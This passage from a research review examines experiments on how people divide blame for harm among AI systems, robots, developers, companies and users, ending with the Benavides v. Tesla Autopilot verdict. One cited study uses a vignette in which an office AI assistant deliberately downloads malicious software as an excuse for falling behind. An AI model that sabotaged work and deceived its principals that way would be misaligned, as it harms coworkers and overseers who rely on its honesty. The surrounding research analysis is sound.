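These experiments varied the robot's intention, so they don't show that more harm brings more blame. In the fatal story, participants rated the severity of Lucy's injury at 6.97 out of 7 whether George killed her on purpose or by accident, so the extra blame on the robot can't have come from a worse injury. Under Schein and Gray's definition, intentional damage is more harmful than accidental damage, so a supporter of dyadic morality could say that perceived harm increased. But nobody asked participants how harmful the act was.

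The injuries in the finger story also differed slightly. Lucy needs stitches and a few days off when George cuts her on purpose, but returns to work the next day when he does it by accident. Participants rated the intentional injury as more severe (3.15 against 2.59), so the largest effect of intention in the table may include a small effect of severity.

The death and the cut finger were judged by two separately recruited groups. When the harm was accidental, the average blame score was about one point higher after the death for the robot, the company and the developers. When it was intentional, the company and the developers again received more blame after the death, but the robot's score was almost identical (4.35 and 4.30). Once people think a robot meant to hurt someone, the severity of the harm may make little difference to how much they blame it. This evidence is only suggestive, because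 the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two experiments.

### Blaming a robot that seems to feel

Sullivan and Fosso Wamba expected people to blame the intentional robot more because it would seem to have more of a mind. They asked participants to rate George's perceived agency, which included abilities such as remembering and reasoning, and its perceived experience, which included being conscious, getting angry and feeling embarrassed.

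| Story and version | Perceived agency (1–7) | Perceived experience (1–7) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lucy dies, accident | 4.76 | 1.82 |
| Lucy dies, no motive given | 5.49 | 2.20 |
| Lucy dies, on purpose | 5.53 | 2.65 |
| Finger cut, accident | 4.99 | 1.94 |
| Finger cut, on purpose | 5.49 | 2.82 |
| Company loses money, accident | 5.42 | 2.11 |
| Company loses money, on purpose | 5.75 | 2.36 |

Participants attributed more agency and more experience to George when it injured or killed Lucy on purpose than when it did so by accident. But in a mediation test, only experience helped explain the extra blame, and the path through agency was close to zero in both experiments. Dyadic morality would predict the reverse. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba suggest that people expect a moral agent to feel empathy for others, much as Hu and colleagues argued in their work on discrimination by AI.

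Their scale may have been poorly suited to detecting an effect of agency, though. It covered remembering things, recognizing someone, reasoning and communicating, and the story had already told participants that George could learn and recognize faces. Malle found that perceived agency splits into two parts, moral self-regulation and perceiving and communicating, and most of these abilities belonged to the second. The scale left out planning, self-control and telling right from wrong, which seem more relevant to blame.

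The agency ratings also suggest that the malfunction had more effect than the intention. Participants rated George's agency nearly the same when George killed Lucy on purpose as when the story gave no motive, and lower only when George malfunctioned. They may have thought that a broken robot was less capable.

The stories may also have influenced the ratings of experience. The intentional killing version ended with the statement that it was unclear whether George felt remorse, which invited participants to think about its feelings. The accidental version had no such statement. But perceived experience also rose in the finger experiment, where neither version mentioned remorse, so the statement can't be the whole explanation.

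The lost-profits result is a bigger problem for the proposed chain. Participants blamed the robot more when it caused the loss on purpose, but they did not reliably rate its agency or experience differently. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba conclude that people attribute more mind to a robot only when it hurts a human. But the result also shows that people can blame a robot more without clearly seeing more of a mind in it.

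Even where the mediation test worked, the causation could run the other way, as Sullivan and Fosso Wamba acknowledge.

### A patient who lives or dies

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) varied the harm itself. Across three studies, they asked 1,153 people how much an AI system, its developer and the organization using it were each to blame for a decision, from 0 ("no blame at all") to 6 ("extreme blame").

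In the first study, 209 Americans read that a technology firm's AI system rejects Taylor, a recent graduate, for a job as a software developer. The system gives her no reason, cites her lack of experience, or cites the fact that she is a woman.

The other two studies were set in an emergency room. A patient named Taylor has had nausea and discomfort in her left arm for three days, which can be signs of a heart attack. The hospital's AI system classifies her as non-critical, again for no stated reason, for a medical reason, or because she is a woman. After eight hours, either a doctor examines her and prescribes medication, or she has a heart attack and dies. The second study had 406 participants. The third had 538, and in some of its stories the patient was African American or had signs of kidney failure.

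The system makes the same decision whether Taylor lives or dies, so these studies test the effect of the outcome separately from the effect of the decision. In each row of the table, the number before the arrow is the average blame in the milder version of the story.

| What changed | AI system | Developer | Firm or hospital |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Discriminatory reason instead of none** | | | |
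| Job application | 3.25 → 3.18 | 3.51 → 5.25 | 3.91 → 5.07 |
| Hospital, second study | 3.62 → 3.71 | 4.27 → 4.96 | 4.74 → 5.06 |
| Hospital, third study | 3.05 → 3.17 | 3.88 → 4.88 | 4.65 → 4.93 |
| **Patient dies instead of receiving medication** | | | |
| Hospital, second study | 3.15 → 3.75 | 4.16 → 4.63 | 4.40 → 5.16 |
| Hospital, third study | 2.74 → 3.54 | 4.02 → 4.47 | 4.35 → 5.17 |

Lima and colleagues conclude that unfairness and harmfulness increased blame on developers and users but had "little to no effect" on blame for the AI system. Their results support this for unfairness. When an AI system told Taylor it had rejected her for being a woman, participants blamed the system no more than when it gave no reason, but they blamed its developer far more.

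The results don't support the same conclusion about harm, which had a modest effect on blame for the AI system, but one at least as large as its effect on blame for the developer. When Taylor died, blame on the AI system rose by 0.60 points in one hospital study and 0.80 in the other, slightly more than blame on the developer in both. In standard deviations, the increases were about 0.3 to 0.4 for the AI system, a little under 0.3 for the developer, and about 0.5 for the hospital.

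These studies are the best evidence that perceived harm affects blame for a machine. The patient's death accounted for 39% of the variation in how harmful people thought the decision was, after allowing for the story's other features, so changing the outcome clearly changed how much harm people perceived. But perceived harm and unfairness weren't completely separate, since participants also thought the system's decision was less fair when the patient died, and more harmful when the system gave a discriminatory reason.

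In the job study, people who saw the decision as more harmful also blamed everyone more. The correlation was 0.49 for the developer, 0.35 for the firm and 0.20 for the AI system. Without an experiment that varied harm separately, these correlations can't show that perceived harm matters much more for blaming developers than for blaming AI systems. The discriminatory reason may have increased both the harm people saw and their blame for the developer.

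Lima and colleagues suggest that blame depends partly on control. Developers decide how a system reaches and explains its decisions, while a hospital decides whether to use it on patients who might die. This would explain why the unfair reason mattered most for the developer and the death mattered most for the hospital. But the researchers didn't measure how much control people thought each had.

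### People who won't blame a machine

Participants disagreed sharply about how much to blame an AI system, which the average rating doesn't show. After rating the blame, participants explained their answers, and two of the researchers sorted the explanations into categories. They excluded 160 people whose answers were unclear, who thought the decision was correct, or who blamed nobody in particular.

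Of the remaining 993 people, 417 pointed to the machine's role or said that it was to blame, while 174 rejected the idea of blaming software, with comments such as "blame cannot be assigned to software." There were also 443 answers about the system's programming and 194 about how people used or supervised it. Some answers fitted more than one category.

People who accepted the idea of blaming a machine blamed the AI system about as much as its developer and user, while those who rejected the idea gave it almost no blame. In the statistical model, the two groups differed by about 3.1 points on the seven-point scale, several times the effect of the patient's death.

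People who blamed the machine blamed its developer slightly more (by 0.33 points) than people who didn't blame the machine.

Lima and colleagues think people first decide whether blaming a machine makes sense. They report that the death no longer affected blame on the AI system once they took people's explanations into account. But people gave their explanations after rating the blame, so someone who had just given the machine a 6 was likely to write that the machine was at fault. The explanation may be little more than the rating put into words, which would explain why it predicts the rating better than anything in the story does.

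The other problem, a statistical one, is that the estimate that was no longer reliable, 0.30 points, applies only to stories in which the AI system gave no reason. Averaged over all three kinds of reason in the same model, the death added an estimated blame of roughly half a point on the AI system, compared with about 0.4 for the developer.

A better test would change people's attitude toward blaming machines and then measure blame. Lima and colleagues tried something similar in the third study. They told some participants that the hospital's system had learned from past cases without explicit rules from its developers, hoping to make it seem more autonomous, but this changed people's beliefs too little to test the idea.

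### Other evidence on worse outcomes

Blame on the AI system clearly increased with harm in both hospital studies. In Stuart and Kneer's potato-farm experiment, participants blamed the robot less when people became ill, but the difference was barely significant.

The choice of questions may also have affected the results. Participants in the potato study could blame only Jarvis, so those who thought a human was responsible could express this only by giving the robot a low blame rating. Participants in the hospital studies could also blame the developer and the hospital, so they had less reason to give the machine a low rating.

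Research on car crashes is more consistent with the hospital studies. Stuart and Kneer cite work by Hong in which people blamed an AI driver more than a human driver for the same accident, and the difference grew as the harm increased.

Outcomes also affect how people treat someone who relies on a machine. In an experiment reported in *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), one participant entrusted a risky financial decision to another, who could make it alone or hand it over to an algorithm. The first participant then rewarded or penalized the second, and the results of the investment strongly influenced this judgment even when an algorithm had made the decision. But the penalty fell on the person who had used the algorithm, so the experiment can't show whether a bad result increases blame on the algorithm itself.

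PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment that varied severity by giving a chatbot a moral dilemma with or without a risk of death. The chatbot only gave its opinion and hurt nobody, so the experiment can't test how people blame a machine for harm it has caused.

### Does a harmful robot seem to have more or less of a mind?

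Sullivan and Fosso Wamba found that a robot seemed to have more of a mind when it hurt someone on purpose. Swiderska and Küster (2020) had found nearly the reverse in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, which tested two conflicting predictions. According to moral typecasting, seeing a robot as the agent of a wrong should make it seem more able to think and plan. According to research on dehumanization, people deny human capacities to wrongdoers, so a cruel robot should seem to have less of a mind.

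In one experiment, 125 people read about an elderly man who trips while walking. His caregiver robot either attacks him or fails to support him. Participants attributed less agency and consciousness to the robot that attacked, but about the same capacity to feel. However, they rated the attack only 2.86 on a scale where 7 meant "definitely intentional", which was not reliably higher than the rating for the failure to help (2.40). The experiment therefore may not have tested reactions to an intentionally harmful robot.

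Another 112 people saw a picture of a robot attacking the man with a club, reaching out to catch him, or doing nothing. This time, ratings of the robot's agency and consciousness didn't reliably differ between the pictures. People rated the robot with the club as less able to feel than the helpful one (2.67 against 3.39 on a seven-point scale), but not less than the one that did nothing (2.42). Swiderska and Küster note that the helpful robot's expression may have looked like fear for the man, which could have made it seem more emotional.

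Their clearest result came from showing 129 people short animations without weapons. In each one, a robot or a human either kicked a man in the back or ran to help him as he fell. Viewers saw less agency, experience and consciousness in the attacker than in the helper, and this was equally true of robots and humans.

Viewers also thought the man suffered less when he appeared with a robot than with a human (5.68 against 6.09). This seems to conflict with Hidalgo's finding that people saw accidents as more harmful when a car had no driver. Swiderska and Küster suggest that an injury seems less serious when a lesser mind inflicts it. But their comparison combined animations of the man being kicked with animations of him being helped, so it doesn't show that a robot's kick in particular seemed less painful.

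The two sets of experiments may have reached different results because they compared the harmful robot with different alternatives. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba mostly used a malfunctioning robot, which seems especially mindless. Swiderska and Küster used a helpful robot in their pictures and animations, and helping someone who falls may suggest both understanding and concern. A harmful robot could therefore seem to have more of a mind than a malfunctioning one but less than a helpful one.

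Comparisons with a more neutral robot show smaller differences. The robot that killed Lucy on purpose seemed somewhat more able to feel than the one with no stated motive, but did not seem to have more agency. The robot with the club and the one that did nothing received similar ratings. These results don't show that harm by itself leads people to attribute more mind to a robot, because the robot's apparent intention also changed in each case.

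The potato experiment separates them by varying whether people became ill while keeping constant what Jarvis knew. Stuart and Kneer found that the illness had no overall effect on how much knowledge or desire participants attributed to Jarvis. Knowing about the pollution and wanting it are only two parts of a mind, but they matter most when people decide whether someone is to blame.

### Which links in the chain hold?

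Experimental evidence suggests that people blame an AI more when they see it as having more of a mind. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, first found this correlation using scenarios inspired by real events. Two further studies varied how much of a mind the AI seemed to have, and people were again more likely to blame it when it seemed to have more.

The table separates links that researchers have tested by randomly changing the supposed cause from those that rest on correlations.

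| Proposed link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Intention increases blame on the machine | Shown in all three of Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's experiments |
| A worse outcome increases blame on the machine | Shown in two hospital experiments by Lima and colleagues, but Stuart and Kneer found the reverse |
| A worse outcome increases blame on developers and users | Shown in the hospital experiments, with the larger effect for users |
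| An unfair reason increases blame on the machine | Failed in all three studies by Lima and colleagues, although it increased blame on developers |
| A worse outcome makes the machine seem to have more of a mind | Failed in the one experiment that kept the machine's knowledge constant |
| Intentional harm makes the machine seem to have more of a mind | Experiments conflict, depending on the comparison |
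| More perceived mind increases blame on the machine | Shown in Joo's experiments |
| Perceived experience explains why intention increases blame | Correlation only |
| Perceived agency explains why intention increases blame | Failed, but with a narrow measure of agency |

People blame a machine more when its decision leads to a death and when it seems to have more of a mind, but nobody has shown that the death increases blame by making the machine seem to have more of a mind. People may simply be reacting to the death, just as they blame a person more when bad luck leads to a bad outcome.

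People already think developers can plan and prevent harm, and they judge companies in much the same way. A death can therefore increase blame on developers and hospitals without changing anyone's opinion of what the machine can think or feel.

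## What shifts blame between the machine and the people behind it?

When Stanford's medical center distributed COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians got a dose, although the residents were working on the front lines. Some administrators and people working from home were on the list to get one. The center's leaders apologized and attributed the oversight to "very complex algorithms", and some of the protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks."

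Joo uses this incident to show how the people in charge might deflect blame onto software. The doctors missed out on the same doses whoever was at fault, so the harm alone doesn't determine how to divide the blame among the software, its programmers and the managers who relied on it. Researchers have therefore tested other factors that might shift blame, including how humanlike the software seems.

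### Software with a name and a hobby

Joo ran three studies in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In the first, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as a photo program that labels pictures of African Americans "gorillas". They rated from 1 to 7 how much of a mind the AI had, and divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government.

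For each extra point of perceived mind, participants gave the AI 3.8 percentage points more of the responsibility and the company 3.0 points less. The programmer's and the government's shares didn't reliably change. Perceived experience was associated with a 4.1-point increase in the AI's share, compared with 1.0 for perceived agency. These are all correlations. Because the shares had to add up to 100%, some other share had to fall when the AI's rose, so the only informative part is that the drop was mostly in the company's share.

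In the second study, Joo changed how much of a mind the AI seemed to have. Some participants read that the AI was called Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and coffee, owns a dog and loves *Star Wars*. Others read the same story without this description. Perceived mind averaged 3.03 for Tay and 2.31 for the plain AI, and participants blamed Tay 0.66 points more on a seven-point scale.

This time, participants rated each party's fault separately, and blame on the programmers, the company and the government did not fall when the AI was Tay. It was slightly higher, though not reliably. Because of a technical problem, the 163 participants gave only 216 responses, so the study could have missed a small decrease.

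In the third study, 101 participants again divided 100% of the responsibility, this time after reading about an AI that lets a three-year-old watch a cartoon of a woman bleeding in an escalator. The story explained what the company, the programmer and the team managing the AI had each done. For half the participants, the AI was Tony, a "fun-loving guy" who plays guitar, is aware of his situation and can make intentional decisions. Participants gave Tony a larger share of the responsibility than the plain AI (*d* = 0.35), and gave the company a smaller share when the AI was Tony (*d* = −0.34). The programmer's and the management team's shares stayed about the same.

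Both results only just passed a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction, and neither would have passed the usual two-tailed test (*p* would be about 0.09). Joo had predicted that people would blame the AI more, so a one-tailed test is easier to defend for that result than for the company, because Joo had made no prediction about who would benefit. The description of Tony also told participants more than that he was humanlike. If an AI can make intentional decisions, participants could reasonably think it had more to do with what the child saw.

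The evidence that a humanlike AI can serve as a scapegoat is weak. Participants assigned the company less responsibility only when they had to divide a fixed total, and even then they held the company more responsible than the AI.

*Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2024) also found that people can blame a robot more without blaming humans less. In two of the experiments, participants attributed more agency to a machine involved in an accident, and blamed it more, when the story called it an "autonomous robot" instead of a "machine". But they blamed the humans responsible for its safe operation about the same either way. Unlike Joo, Dawtry and Callan found no sign that perceived experience mattered.

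### Who was in control?

*Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2024) varied how involved the human was. This is more relevant than giving an AI a dog, which doesn't change who could have prevented the harm. The study compared human drivers with people using autonomous vehicles, and human soldiers with soldiers who had handed their duties to a robot. The harm was identical in each comparison.

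Participants blamed drivers more than users of autonomous vehicles, and soldiers who acted themselves more than soldiers who sent a robot. They blamed the manufacturer and the technology company's executives more when the human was less involved or knew less about the programming that led to the harm. The pattern was the same whether participants rated each party separately or divided a total amount of blame among them, so the question format can't explain it, though it might explain Joo's result.

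This fits the theory that people blame someone for an unintentional harm if that person could and should have prevented it. A passenger who doesn't know how a car will behave in an emergency can do little to prevent harm, while the executives who approved its programming had the knowledge and authority to do so.

But giving up control doesn't always protect people from blame. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* describes a survey about surgical robots that harm a patient. Respondents held the surgeon most responsible when the surgeon was controlling the robot, and the manufacturer when the robot had a technical fault. When the robot worked autonomously, no party received a clear majority, but respondents still named the surgeon most often, although the surgeon had little part in the decisions. The paper links this to what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple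 zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, a person near a complex machine may take the blame for the whole system's failure. Perhaps people expect a surgeon to look after a patient whatever the equipment, and expect much less from someone riding in a car.

A person may supervise an AI that makes the decisions, or make the decisions with an AI's advice. *When Are Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Agents Faulted for Wrongdoing?* (Shank, DeSanti and Maninger, 2019) compared both arrangements with a human or an AI deciding alone, using four stories based on real wrongs by AI systems. Participants found supervisors less at fault than people who decided alone or followed an AI's advice. But in both joint arrangements, they found the human more at fault than the AI.

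The same distinction could matter in hiring. People may blame managers more for choosing applicants from an algorithm's recommendations than for only checking decisions the algorithm has already made, even if the same women are rejected.

### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) uses stories about cars in which one driver steers and a second monitors the first and can take over. Either driver can be a human or a machine. For example, Tesla's Autopilot steers while a human monitors it, and Toyota's Guardian monitors while a human steers.

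Awad and colleagues described two kinds of fatal crash. In one, the first driver is on a safe course, but the second takes over and swerves into a pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, and it made little difference whether that driver was the human or the machine. In the first experiment, making the mistake raised ratings by 64 points out of 100, while being human raised them by only 2.

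In the other kind of crash, the first driver heads for the pedestrian and the second fails to intervene, so both are at fault. In all five experiments, participants blamed the human more than the machine for these crashes, but the size of the gap varied widely. The ratings in the first three experiments combine blame with causal responsibility.

| Experiment | Participants in the comparison | Extra points for the human (0–100) |
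|---|---:|---:|
| First, short stories | 786 | 16.9 |
| Second, short stories | 382 | 17.5 |
| Third, five pedestrians die where one could have | 389 | 3.6 |
| Fourth, realistic news reports | 375 | 10.7 |
| Fifth, same design, representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The fourth and fifth experiments used the same design but recruited participants differently. The difference was three quarters smaller in the sample that best represents Americans. The paper's title is still accurate, but a difference of 2.6 points would hardly affect most people's view of a crash.

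Whether a human shared control of the car had a larger effect. In the second experiment, the machine side (either the car or its manufacturer) averaged 75.6 when the car was fully automated, 59.5 when it was steering with a human monitor, and 48.5 when it was monitoring a human driver. In the last two cases, the human had also made a mistake. This may help explain why people blame the machine side heavily in stories about driverless cars, where no human shares the driving. But Awad and colleagues didn't include fully automated cars in their representative sample, so this effect might also be smaller among Americans in general.

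Shank and colleagues, by contrast, found that people faulted an AI about as much when it acted alone as when it shared a decision with a human. The difference may come from how clearly the human failed. In the crash stories, readers learn explicitly that both drivers could have saved the pedestrian and neither did, so they have a definite second party to blame.

### Explaining a mistake

Explaining why an AI made its recommendation can also affect blame. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which a total of 911 participants used an AI-based app to help them decide whether mushrooms in pictures were edible or poisonous. They then read a fictional story in which the app misidentifies a mushroom and someone is poisoned.

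In the first study, people blamed the AI less when the app had explained its classifications. The second study may explain why, since how much participants blamed each party depended on whether they thought it had a duty to prevent the poisoning and was able to. Participants also blamed themselves more if they felt able to recognize a wrong classification.

An explanation might therefore reduce blame on the AI by making the user seem more able to catch its mistake. If an app shows that it relied on the color of a mushroom's cap, a user who knows that color is a poor guide has less of an excuse for eating the mushroom. But Leichtmann and colleagues' first study shows only that explanations lowered blame on the AI, and participants may simply have trusted an app that explained itself.

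Blame also depends on whether the explanation reveals a reason that a user could have checked or one that nobody should have programmed. In Lima and colleagues' hiring study, a discriminatory reason raised blame on the developer without lowering it on the AI system.

### From one AI to all the others

People may also think worse of AI systems that had nothing to do with the harm. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis tested this in *The AI Double Standard* with a story about an office assistant that deliberately downloads malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. Its coworkers' work suffers, and many of them get into trouble. In the harmless version, the assistant downloads ordinary software and everyone carries on working.

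In the first experiment, about 720 Americans read about a chatbot or human assistant that behaved either badly or harmlessly. They then rated how prone chatbot assistants or human assistants in general are to immoral behavior, from 1 to 7. They rated chatbot assistants at 3.93 after reading about the bad chatbot and 2.74 after the harmless one. For human assistants, the ratings were 3.49 and 2.67. The bad assistant hurt the reputation of its whole group in both cases, with no reliable difference between chatbots and humans.

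The second experiment asked 684 participants to rate much broader groups, AIs in general and humans in general. The assistant now had a name, Ezal. When Ezal was an AI, its misconduct made participants think worse of all AIs, but a human Ezal's misconduct didn't make them think worse of all humans. Yet they judged the AI Ezal less harshly than the human one.

The researchers call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more alike because AIs are outsiders. A more innocent explanation is that most participants have known hundreds of people, so they learn almost nothing new about humanity from one dishonest assistant, but they may have used only a few AI systems. The ratings also measured suspicion, not blame. Nobody said that other AIs had helped to sabotage the office, and a developer whose product has done nothing wrong may lose customers without anyone holding the developer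 responsible.

### Is blame a fixed sum?

If the total amount of blame were fixed, blaming one party more would mean blaming the others less. A company could then reduce its own blame by getting people to blame its software.

When people have to divide 100% of the blame, giving one party a larger share leaves less for the others, even if people blame the others as much as before. Suppose someone rates an AI's blame at 2 and a company's at 6, which are 25% and 75% of the total. The company then gives its AI a name and a personality, and the person raises the AI's rating to 4 but still gives the company a 6. The AI's share is now 40% and the company's is 60%, a fall of 15 points for the company, although the person blames it as much as before. This could be all that happened in Joo's first and third studies.

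Separate ratings avoid this problem, and some still show blame moving from one party to another. The experiment in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) used a scenario in which a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was either an experienced human or an autonomous AI system. The 307 participants, from the United States, Japan and Germany, rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were on a scale from 1 to 7.

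People thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether the pilot was an AI or a human. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, with a *d* of 0.62 in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. They held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI, with a *d* between 0.58 and 0.73. The average responsibility assigned to the general and the pilot together did not reliably change.

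Some philosophers worry that autonomous weapons will create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a killing. These participants instead held the general responsible for most of what they no longer attributed to the pilot. However, everyone rated the pilot before the general, so some people may have rated the general higher because they had just given the AI a low rating.

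| Study and change | How participants answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joo, first and third studies, AI seems to have more of a mind | Divided 100% | AI's share rose, company's fell |
| Joo, second study, AI seems to have more of a mind | Rated each party | Blame on AI rose, blame on others didn't fall |
| McManus and colleagues, human less involved | Both ways | Blame moved from the human to manufacturers and executives |
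| Awad and colleagues, a human shares control and also errs | Rated each party | Blame on the machine side fell |
| Kneer and Christen, AI pilot replaces human | Rated each party | Pilot's responsibility fell, general's rose |

Blaming one party more doesn't always mean blaming another less. In Lima and colleagues' hospital studies, participants blamed the AI system, its developer and the hospital more when a patient died. Shank and colleagues' participants found people who supervised an AI less at fault than people who decided alone, but didn't find the AI much more at fault, though they may have blamed someone else.

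But blame seems more like a fixed sum when a change in the story moves control from one party to another. A human pilot can refuse to bomb surrendering soldiers, and the general can reasonably expect him to. If the general sends an AI instead, it is the general who decides to trust it. Giving a machine a name and a hobby doesn't transfer any control, so people have no reason to excuse the company. This would also explain the trade-off Meier and colleagues found between a human and a machine that had both contributed to the same harm. It is only an interpretation, because none of these studies varied control and humanlike description separately while asking some people to rate each party's blame and others to divide blame between the parties.

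Even separate ratings may not be fully independent. *The Double Standard of Ownership* points out that asking people about two parties can prompt them to compare the two, and that they might blame either party more if asked about it alone. To test this, researchers would have to ask some participants how much they blame the company and never mention blaming the AI.

### How a jury divided the fault for a crash

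In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami had to divide the fault for a fatal crash in *Benavides v. Tesla*. According to Insurance Journal (2026), George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

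The jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng Tech (2026), citing Electrek. It awarded about $43 million in compensation from Tesla and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than cover a loss. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* that such a large punishment makes no sense when the jury thought the driver was primarily responsible.

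Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to about $129 million, three times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in its latest update, on July 9, 2026.

Awad and colleagues had predicted that when a driver and a car both make mistakes, juries would tend to absolve the manufacturer and so put too little pressure on it to improve its cars. As they expected, the driver got more of the blame, but the manufacturer still faced a bill of $243 million, which is substantial pressure to improve.

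In the survey's representative sample, the estimated blame for a crash with an Autopilot-style car was about 66 out of 100 for the machine side and 70 for the human. These are shares of 49% and 51%, so the Miami jury put a larger share of the fault on the driver than the survey participants did. That may be because McGee was looking for a phone, while the human in the survey simply failed to swerve.

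The comparison is limited because jurors and survey participants have different tasks. Jurors hear evidence and arguments from both sides about what the company knew and did, and must reach a verdict together. Survey participants read a short story alone and answer in a few minutes. Jurors also have to apply the legal rules the judge gives them. Someone's answer to a legal question can therefore differ from their private opinion about blame, as it may have in Bigman and colleagues' experiment on liability for biased hiring.

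Autopilot has no money and can't be a defendant, so a juror who thinks the car drove badly has to assign that fault to Tesla. In Joo's studies, humanlike qualities increased blame on the AI, but in a courtroom that added blame would have to go to the company or the driver.

The jurors' percentages of fault had to add up to 100, so Tesla's 33% could mean either that they thought the company had done little wrong or that they thought the driver had done something much worse. The jury also added $200 million in punitive damages, which didn't have to be divided this way. The award showed that the jury could consider the driver mainly at fault and still want to punish the company severely.

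One verdict can't show how juries usually decide, and there may be few others to compare it with. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla settled a case over a 2023 crash in which a car using Autopilot hit a parked fire truck, so no jury will divide the fault for that death.
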